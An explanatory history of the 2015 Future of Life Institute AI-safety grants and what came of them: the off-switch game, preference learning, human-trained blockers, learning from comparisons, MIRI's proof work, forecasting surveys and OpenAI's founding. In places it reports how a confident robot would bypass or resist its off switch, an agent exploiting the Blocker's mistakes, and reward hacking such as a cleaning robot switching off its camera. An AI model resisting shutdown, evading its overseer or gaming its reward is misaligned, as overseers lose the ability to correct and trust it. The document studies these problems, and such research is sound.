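Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, who knows which it is and never makes a mistake.

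| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Deferring is best because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot keeps its off switch because the switch gives it information, so it needs no separate instruction to obey. In general, if U is the value of the action, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). In the example these are 5 and 3, so the advantage is 3. With a rational person, the advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

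Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p. They allow a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so deferring is worth

½ × 10 × (1 − p) − ½ × 6 × p = 5 − 8p.

The value of deferring falls to 2, the same as acting at once, when p = 0.375. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring them. At p = 0.5, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1.

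A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes by the person. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.2 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.8p, where p is the chance that the person errs, so it should defer only if p is less than about 3 per cent. If it is completely certain that the action is good, it will bypass the person whenever there is any chance of a mistake. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

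They also analysed a person who errs less often when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and suppose the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds strongly to the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

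In the group's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Both papers acknowledge FLI and several other funders, including a new Berkeley centre for human-compatible AI, so the grant was only part of their funding.

### Objections to the off-switch result

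A robot may have the wrong model of the person. Suppose the robot in the example believes that the person errs 40 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. It values deferring at 1.8 and acts at once, although deferring would be worth 4.6. The error is more serious if the robot has wrongly ruled out the possibility that the action is harmful. It would then treat an attempt to switch it off as the person's mistake and, under the theorem, would have a reason to resist.

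One reply is to start the robot with a wide range of possibilities and rule out very little. This helps only if the truth is somewhere in the range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work, and it was still open almost a decade later. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person who sends the robot imperfect signals about their preferences. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. The analysis also assumes that both sides know the robot's starting probabilities, which is unlikely in real applications, according to the paper's conclusion.

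In the original game, the robot also learns only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information could disable the switch, study the person's emails, and then decide for itself. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have little uncertainty left and so little reason to defer. It would act well if it had learned what the person wanted, but, as in the first objection, a robot with a wrong model can become certain of something false.

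Perhaps the largest gap is between the theorem and the machines people build. The game explains why an agent with a suitable goal would accept correction, but not how to train such an agent. The robot in the game already has the person's welfare as its goal and calculates probabilities for what that involves. A trained neural network has no such goal written into it, and its developers can't easily check whether it has learned one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game in the standard form for games with hidden information, which makes variations easier to study, but the robot still aims to maximise the person's utility.

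### Evans and people who procrastinate

Evans worked directly on the smoker's problem. If people depart from rationality in regular ways, a machine can model those departures and infer them along with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled two of them, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). The paper credits the FLI grant by number for all three authors, along with American military research funding.

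To model inconsistency, they divided the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the 100. A month ahead, the person values 100 dollars in 30 days at 3.23 and 110 dollars in 31 days at 3.44, and so plans to wait for the 110. When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches to taking the 100.

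People differ in whether they anticipate this. In the paper's main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive", because she assumed she would still want the café when she got close to the doughnuts. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", because she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that treats every departure from the best path as noise would not explain why either of them acted as she did.

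The team wrote each type of planner as a short program and used software to work backwards from a walk to the planner that probably produced it. The software estimates the person's tastes, beliefs and impatience, how random their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It often gives several plausible answers. For example, Beth might have taken the long route to avoid the doughnuts, or she might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

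Nobody knows an imaginary walker's true preferences, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker believed. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk matched those of the participants.

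In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker who ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so too. A model without inconsistency over time gave doughnuts as the preference. The agreement between the first model and the participants is encouraging but weak, because 54 per cent is only 27 people, close to an even split. People could also make the same mistakes as the model, and the team wanted a better standard than human guesses.

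The researchers had promised in their proposal to run tests on real-world data, but these walks took place on a small grid. They had also asked whether a machine could learn all of human values this way. One obstacle is that different combinations of preference and bias can produce the same behaviour. Somebody who eats doughnuts every day may love them or be bad at resisting them, and a machine can't tell which without assumptions about how people err.

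Some kinds of decision reveal more about people's preferences than others, however. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines yes-or-no decisions that people make without being sure of the facts. For example, a cautious doctor and a bold one will treat the same patients if every diagnosis is certain, but their decisions will differ if many diagnoses are doubtful. An observer can then work out how each doctor weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that uncertainty can make preferences easier to identify, even when the decision-maker is not optimal. Its setting is much simpler than a sequence of actions.

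Evans also helped to write an interactive online textbook on these methods, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the programme's results.

### Blocking an agent's mistakes

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry, Evans and another colleague had a person watch an agent as it learned and block disastrous actions before they took effect. It is unclear whether the FLI grant paid for this work. FLI's list of results doesn't include it, but most of the results listed are from 2016.

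They tested the scheme on three Atari games and chose a "catastrophe" for each, such as shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent each time. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over as a permanent "Blocker". Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

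The Blocker prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong it even worked on an agent that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was any death on the first level, it reduced deaths from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The agent found situations in which the Blocker made mistakes. This was another case of distribution shift, because the agent's behaviour kept changing after the stage from which the Blocker had learned.

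Saunders and colleagues also tried large penalties without blocking. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent gradually forgot how bad they were and had to cause more of them to relearn it. Penalties alone were therefore not enough, but the team estimated that supervising agents in some other Atari games would take years of human attention. Their scheme also works only if events are slow enough for a person to react and dangers can be avoided at the last moment.

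### Christiano and learning from comparisons

Christiano wanted his predicted human operator to guide systems even in areas too complex for the operator to understand without help. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2016 Annual Report* (2017) mentions him with Russell and Evans among the grantees working on machines that act in accordance with human values. However, FLI's selection of the programme's publications includes nothing by him, so no paper clearly came from the grant.

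His best-known work from these years is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano and his co-author Amodei were at OpenAI by then, and another co-author, Legg, was at DeepMind. The team thanked both companies for supporting the research and did not mention FLI. They also thanked Evans, Krakovna and Orseau for reading drafts, so the personal connections are clearer than any link through the grant.

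The method can train a system to do things that few people could demonstrate but most can recognise, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. A second network learns by reinforcement learning to earn the predicted reward, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour.

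If r̂ is the predicted reward, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)),

where each sum covers the steps of one clip. If the first clip's total is 2 points higher, the formula gives 88 per cent. The team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers this to 84 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's answers.

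Inverse reinforcement learning uses this formula to model an imperfectly rational person, with actions in place of clips. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a special case of Russell's cooperative game, in which the person can only state preferences. But they built it from older work on learning from preferences. They described their basic approach as the same as in two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and their way of collecting comparisons as close to that of another 2012 paper.

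With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. It learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned to drive in Enduro better than one standard method that had access to the real score, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours.

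The experiments also produced an example of a badly specified reward. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the aim of Pong. The agent avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to endless rallies. Having people compare newer clips throughout training helped prevent this, because they could see what the agent was now doing and correct the reward model.

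### Conitzer, Sotala and moral concepts

Conitzer and Sotala wanted machines to learn morality, which a list of someone's preferences does not cover. Conitzer's team at Duke observed that AI systems usually judge an action only by its consequences. People also consider rights, family roles, promises and intentions. If two actions lead to the same result but one breaks a promise, most people will see a moral difference between them. The team planned to build these considerations into an AI system.

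By the end of 2016, the team's main publication in the Future of Life Institute's list was "Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence", written for a conference track on new ideas. The team also held workshops where it defended a "bottom-up" approach, in which a machine would learn from cases rather than start with a complete moral theory. Conitzer and other colleagues later built a narrower system. They asked people to compare descriptions of hypothetical patients and used the answers to set priorities in an algorithm that matches kidney donors with recipients. The proposal's general moral adviser, which would handle many kinds of realistic situations, remained a plan.

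Conitzer also hoped that people would compare their judgements with the machine's and notice their own mistakes, such as favouring friends. A machine that learns from many people will average out mistakes that vary from person to person, so the comparison could reveal those. But it would not reveal a prejudice that most of those people share, because the machine would learn the prejudice as part of morality, just as it would learn that the smoker wants to smoke.

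Sotala's project was about the concepts in which people express their values. If a machine learned the concept of harm only from cases of physical injury, it might follow a rule against harm perfectly and still humiliate people. Sotala chose deep learning because deep networks and human minds both seem to organise concepts in layers. He also wanted to find out how much rewards shape the concepts people form. FLI lists no publications or software from this very small project, so the experiments may never have got far.

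### Which ideas reached today's models

Learning from comparisons is the idea that clearly reached the training of today's models. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the 2017 paper and later work that applied human feedback to language models. Christiano and Long Ouyang, another 2015 grantee, both helped write one of those later papers, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). For a language model, people compare two written answers instead of two clips, and the reward model learns which kind of answer they prefer.

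Developers still use this method, but no longer rely on it alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with automatic checks for mathematics and code, and with reward models of human preferences for more general requests. Many developers also have another AI model make some of the comparisons. The 2017 paper led directly to this practice. The 2015 grants are connected to that paper through people and a citation of Russell's game, but there is no evidence that grant money funded the paper.

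Evans's work has had a smaller but traceable influence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that built on learned rewards, cites both his paper on inconsistent people and the 2017 paper. Two robotics papers, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) and *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), cite the work on blocking an agent's actions. Some AI agents that write code now ask for permission before running a risky command, or use a second model to stop it. These safeguards closely resemble the Blocker, but that doesn't show that they came from it, because ordinary software has long asked for confirmation before deleting files.

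The same caution applies to the cooperative game and to Sotala's project. A chatbot that asks what its user means behaves a little like Russell's robot, but its developers usually train it to give answers that people rate highly, not to calculate probabilities for what the user values. Language models have also learned a great deal about moral concepts, roughly as Sotala hoped machines would, because developers trained them on enormous amounts of text.

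Evans's central idea, an explicit model of people's systematic mistakes, is largely absent from the standard method. The formula for comparisons still treats a rater's errors as noise. If raters regularly prefer answers that flatter them or agree with them, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly, and more comparisons will reinforce this. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, and developers were still trying to reduce it in 2026.

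## The projects on agent theory, proof, forecasting and policy

The other twenty-seven awards totaled about $5.1 million, three-quarters of the money. Only two of them, to Steunebrink and Herd, were mainly for work on learning systems. Several other researchers later turned to learning systems too, so the 2015 plans don't fully reflect what people did. Many grants ran until 2018, but the Future of Life Institute's list of results mostly stops in 2016.

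### MIRI, Kumar and trusting a successor

Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI received $250,000. In the proposal, Fallenstein compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's, who derived the equation for an ideal rocket in 1903, decades before anyone could fly to space. MIRI likewise wanted simple models of corrigible agents, agents that are part of the world they reason about, and agents that cooperate. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to write software for agents that must trust their successors.

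The priorities document had explained that such an agent can't prove that its own system of proof is consistent. Its designers might try to fix this by having it accept that whatever it can prove is true. Löb's theorem shows why this fails. For any action, let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then this action is safe".

1. Suppose that L is provable.
2. The agent can then prove what L states, that if L is provable, the action is safe. It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
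3. Putting these together, it can prove that the action is safe.
4. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the action is safe.

The agent has shown that if L is provable, the action is safe. This statement is L itself, so L is provable, and the agent concludes that the action is safe. The same argument works for any action, so an agent that trusts itself completely can "prove" that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

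Kumar planned to build toy agents that used some of the partial solutions others had worked out on paper. He expected existing proof software to handle self-reference badly and hoped to encourage its developers to improve it. In April 2016, Kumar, Fallenstein and six others spent three days on the subject at a MIRI workshop. The Future of Life Institute lists the workshop but no paper by Kumar.

Another MIRI paper, by Andrew Critch, applied Löb's theorem to cooperation between programs. If two programs each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, they both cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. This is because if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable. Critch showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs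 up to a certain length, as any real program must, provided that the limit is high enough.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked on logical uncertainty, one of the problems in MIRI's technical agenda. They treated the probability of each mathematical statement as a price in a betting market. If the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 per cent for digits far beyond those anyone had computed, a trader could get steadily richer by betting against it, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. They described a procedure that adjusts its prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The procedure also comes to trust its own future probabilities, which partly avoids the difficulty with proofs. Fallenstein's abstract did not propose a learning procedure, but this is one, though it is far too slow to use.

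Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a "quantilizer", an agent that ranks the actions people might ordinarily take by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of looking for the best possible action. Each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. If an ordinary action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, an agent that picks from the top 1 per cent has at most a one in 10,000 chance. The limit holds even if the ranking is badly wrong, but the designers need a safe range of actions to start from, and the risk adds up over many actions.

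Corrigible agents were the main example in Fallenstein's summary, but MIRI's only listed piece with corrigibility in its title is a forum post by Taylor. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote the most relevant paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents". They considered a robot that can carry boxes in from outside or sort boxes indoors. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person interrupts it and brings it in. The robot could learn from this to stay indoors.

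Whether it does depends on how it learns. Suppose that carrying boxes earns 10 points and sorting them earns 7, but a person interrupts half of the trips outside, and those trips earn nothing. A standard method called Sarsa values going outside by what the robot goes on to do there, including what it is forced to do. The average is 5 points, so the robot learns to prefer sorting. Another standard method, Q-learning, values going outside by the best action available there, which is still worth 10, so the interruptions don't change the robot's preference for going out. Armstrong and Orseau proved that Q-learning has this property in general, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa has it too after a small change. Temporary interruptions are an easier problem than switching off a capable agent for good, but the paper was a collaboration between an AI risk researcher and a machine learning researcher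 on an algorithm that people were using. FLI doesn't specify which grant supported the paper, but Bostrom's is the most likely, because Armstrong worked at FHI.

MIRI and FHI also held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in June 2016. More than fifty people from 25 institutions came, including Russell, Dietterich, Selman and Rossi.

Bas Steunebrink, who attended two of the workshops, had rejected MIRI's approach in his own proposal. He argued that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, run into Löb's theorem, and require a machine to find improvements that it can prove are good, which is hopelessly slow. He preferred to let machines test their changes against experience. His group's papers from 2016 include "Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" and an argument that AI needs a theory of tasks so that researchers can test machines systematically. His criticisms of proof are fair,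 but testing also has a weakness. A change that does no harm in any situation the machine has met so far may do a great deal in a new one, and reversing the change won't always undo the harm.

### Proof projects that moved towards learning

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make it easier to verify cars, aircraft and robots. His group had already used its software, KeYmaera, to analyse an aircraft collision avoidance system, but this took considerable effort. The grant supported the group's work on a new version, KeYmaera X, and on proof certificates that others can check independently.

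A simple braking problem shows what such a proof covers. A car travels at speed v and can brake at a rate B, so it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. Its computer makes a decision every ε seconds. If it decides to accelerate at a rate A, the car covers vε + Aε²/2 before the next decision and is then going faster. It can accelerate safely only if the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least

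v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking B = 5 and maximum acceleration A = 2 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. If its controller updates every half second, the car may accelerate only when a stationary obstacle ahead is at least 54.35 metres away. KeYmaera X can prove that a car following this rule never hits the obstacle, whatever else its controller does.

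The rule doesn't depend on who or what is driving, so it also works for a system that learns. The system can try any action that the formula permits, and a safe action such as braking replaces any other. "Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems" (2020) describes several groups' methods for limiting a reinforcement learning system with proved formulas. Platzer and his student Nathan Fulton developed one in "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods" (2018). The limit comes with a proof, unlike the Blocker that Evans and his colleagues trained on a person's decisions.

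The proof assumes that the car brakes as the model predicts, which may be false on ice. Fulton and Platzer addressed this in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their system starts with several models of its surroundings, discards those that its observations contradict, and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. The guarantee holds only if at least one of the models is right. Another difficulty is that the formula refers to distances and speeds, whereas many learning systems go directly from camera images to actions. The proof does not cover a car that misjudges the distance.

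Platzer's project therefore moved into learning, though his abstract mentioned only "AI-based" systems. Fulton presented work supported by the grant at a workshop in April 2016, so the same people were involved. But the 2019 paper came out after the three years of FLI funding, and there is no clear evidence that FLI paid for either paper on learning. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites both papers.

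Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 for probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy. A self-driving car, for example, might need to know how many of the situations its model allows involve a pedestrian stepping into the road, and there may be far too many to count. Several of the project's papers estimate such numbers by adding random constraints. Each constraint applies to a random selection of the model's yes-or-no variables and requires an even number of them to be "yes", which rules out about half of the situations. If some situations usually remain after 20 constraints but usually none remain after a few more, there were about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, to begin with. The program only has to check whether any situation is left, and repeating the test gives an estimate with a known margin of error. Constraints on many variables are slow to check, but constraints on few variables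 give less reliable estimates. A 2016 paper by the group worked on reducing this tradeoff.

Ermon later became much better known for his work on machine learning. He helped develop diffusion models, which generate images, and co-wrote the 2023 paper on Direct Preference Optimization, a way to train language models on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. Nothing suggests that FLI funded this later work.

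If later work counted, Fallenstein's, Platzer's and Ermon's projects would join those with some role for learning, and the share of project money going to such projects would rise from 58 to 73 per cent. Only Fallenstein's would be reclassified because of papers that FLI credits to its grants.

Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon programmed its mobile robots to describe where they had been, in more or less detail depending on who was asking. FLI lists two papers on this from 2016, but nothing from Alex Aiken, who planned to write inference programs together with proofs that the programs obey the laws of probability.

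### Ethics, incentives and brain-like networks

Francesca Rossi received $275,000, the second-largest project grant, to build ethical limits into decisions that people and machines make together. She planned to keep each participant's preferences separate from what ethical principles permit, so that a group could not simply vote for something forbidden. She also proposed that machines learn the principles, but her listed papers are mainly about representing principles and combining them with preferences. She wrote one of her 2016 papers with the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had spoken in San Juan.

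The work on David Parkes's project is harder to identify, but a 2016 paper by Aristide Tossou and Christos Dimitrakakis fits his plan to study learning agents that protect privacy. The agent in the paper repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, such as medical treatments, and adds enough noise to its records that its choices reveal very little about any one patient.

Long Ouyang noticed that software that writes programs from a user's examples is "truthful rather than helpful". Asked for a word that starts with the letter a, it might answer "a". He wanted the software to consider why the user had chosen those examples. FLI lists no papers from this project or from Seth Herd's project on a brain-like network, and apparently none from Adrian Weller's project on AI agents that police other agents. Daniel Weld wanted to stop planning systems from causing harmful side effects, and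 FLI lists only a newspaper-style article from him.

### The surveys of machine learning researchers

Bart Selman received $24,950 to study whether the theory of computation limits how far machines can surpass people. He wrote in his abstract, which the Future of Life Institute published, that AI researchers generally agreed that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. A year later, a survey that AI Impacts helped run found no such agreement.

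*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine learning researchers. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 people replied, or 21 per cent. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, for example the years by which they thought this was 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by 2061.

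The answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey instead asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is logically much the same question, and their average answer was 122 years. People with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. The respondents were somewhat less experienced and less cited than the researchers who did not reply, though neither experience nor citations predicted people's forecasts.

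The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument about the dangers of very capable AI. Seventy per cent of those asked thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63 per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Many of them evidently agreed with Russell that the problem was real and with Andrew Ng that it could wait. The survey is better evidence of what machine learning researchers believed than the signatures on the open letter, because the team invited everyone who had published at the two conferences and asked a specific question.

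FLI's grant of $49,310 probably paid for part of the survey. The paper acknowledges support from FLI, FHI and the Open Philanthropy Project, and the grant was funding a part-time researcher at AI Impacts when the survey took place. In her grant abstract, though, Grace proposed to compare the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, not to run a survey. There is no breakdown of who paid for what, and Grace and Owain Evans, another grantee, both had posts at FHI.

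The survey attracted a great deal of attention, and Grace has led three more since.

| Survey | Replies | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The figures for 2023 come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025. They invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the same month, gives a response rate of 15 per cent and argues that worried researchers did not drive the results. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than humans,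 the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, the same as among all respondents. The results of the fourth survey, from 2024, had not yet been published.

The forecast dates are much less reliable than the evidence about opinion. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Some of the 2016 forecasts were also far too slow. The median respondent expected AI to take 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, but AI systems were solving major open problems within about ten.

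### Policy, weapons and teaching

Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million grant paid for the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Oxford and Cambridge were to run jointly. He wanted governments and companies to have policies ready before AI surpassed people in most areas. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he said the danger could come from irresponsible governments as well as from the technology. By 2016 the centre had held a workshop on controlling advanced AI and another on policy, at which participants looked for weaknesses in the centre's research agenda. Bostrom also published a paper on whether AI developers should share their work openly.

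The centre did not last as a separate institution. FHI's later policy work grew around the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2016 survey, set up there in 2018. The governance centre left Oxford in 2021 and became independent, and FHI closed in 2024.

Heather Roff used her $136,918 grant to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should mean, since many governments had adopted the phrase without defining it. In April 2016 she and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wrote a briefing paper for diplomats at the United Nations talks in Geneva. They argued that control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the people using it, a real chance for them to intervene in time, and someone accountable. Roff also compiled a public database of weapons that already had some autonomous functions.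 Many of these weapons did not learn, which supports her view that the problem was already present in 2015.

Most of the other projects in this area produced papers and talks. Peter Asaro wrote about who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm that its makers could not foresee. Michael Wellman examined the ethics of trading programs. In 2017, Paula Boddington, who worked with Michael Wooldridge at Oxford, published a book on codes of ethics for AI. Seth Baum mapped the steps that could lead to superintelligence, and Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled which kinds of safety work to fund first. FLI lists no results from Michael Webb's study of taxes in an automated economy.

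Open Philanthropy briefly reviewed the six policy and strategy projects in 2017, without naming them. It thought that it would probably not have funded any of them directly, and that some might have happened without FLI.

Open Philanthropy thought more highly of the two training programmes. Anna Salamon's Center for Applied Rationality planned a workshop to teach 45 AI students to recognise biases in their own reasoning about AI. Jacob Steinhardt's grant supported SPARC, a summer programme for exceptionally gifted school students, with classes on AI and its effects on society. Open Philanthropy later funded both organisations itself.

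The remaining two grants paid for meetings. Moshe Vardi planned a one-day summit on AI and jobs in Washington. Wendell Wallach organised workshops on controlling autonomous machines at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. Russell and Selman were among the chairs. Twenty-five people attended the first workshop, in April 2016. For the second, the organisers deliberately invited some scientists who had never worked on the problem.

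## What changed afterwards, and who gets the credit, 2015 to 2026

After the San Juan conference, machine learning researchers and AI risk researchers ran workshops and wrote papers together, and in several cases took jobs at the same companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits its own work with much of this. Its *2015 Annual Report* lists a series of events as results of the conference, the open letters and the grants, but at least one of them was already being organised before the conference. The AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, where MIRI presented its corrigibility paper, had asked for papers the previous autumn. It took place in Austin on 25 January 2015, three weeks after the San Juan meeting, though FLI dates it to the spring.

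### Letters and conference sessions

In FLI's next open letter, published in July 2015, Russell, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh and others called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year over 22,000 people had signed, more than 3,000 of them AI or robotics researchers. Brynjolfsson, who had helped to organise the San Juan meeting, led a group that wrote a letter on AI and the economy. According to FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), the San Juan meeting and its letter inspired the economy letter. The same people were plainly involved throughout, but the cause was not always new, since an international campaign against autonomous weapons had been running since 2013.

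In 2018 FLI went further and asked people to pledge not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind and Hassabis both signed. In 2026 the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts that Turner had tried and failed to stop the company from letting the American military use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Signing an FLI document therefore did not reliably predict what the signatory's company would do later.

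The December 2015 NIPS symposium "Algorithms Among Us", where Ng made his remark about Alpha Centauri, has a firmer link to San Juan. All three of the organisers named earlier had attended the conference there, as had Richard Mallah of FLI, who helped them. But Osborne had been studying the effect of machine learning on jobs since at least 2013, so he might have organised something similar anyway.

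In June 2016, Steinhardt ran a workshop on making machine learning reliable outside the laboratory. It was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the two main conferences for the people FLI had wanted to reach. Open Philanthropy reports that its grant to FLI supported the workshop, and thought it had helped the field to grow.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, the day after the NIPS symposium. Its backers pledged a billion dollars. Musk co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Musk recruited Sutskever from Google and called him "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". Musk, Sutskever and Hassabis had all been in San Juan, and Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, was the one Musk most wanted to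 counter.

OpenAI used some of the language of safety from the start. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI has published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

Musk himself traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. He told a court in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page, he said, replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", Musk said, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He wanted the opposite of Google, and he thought that meant an open-source nonprofit.

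Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, so describing the founding as a matter of principle helped his case. But the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) had published a similar account before he sued. In that account, Musk and Page stopped speaking after a party in the summer of 2015, and a few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to OpenAI. The jury did not have to decide whose history was right, because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

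The San Juan conference brought together several of the main figures, but there is little sign that it led to OpenAI's founding. Musk was already worried about AI in August 2014, and Google already owned DeepMind.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and three colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set out five ways in which a learning system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as the example throughout:

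- The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker (negative side effects).
- It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to decide which stray objects to throw away, and can't ask a person about every one (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learned to clean in an office and then works in a factory, where its habits are dangerous (distribution shift).

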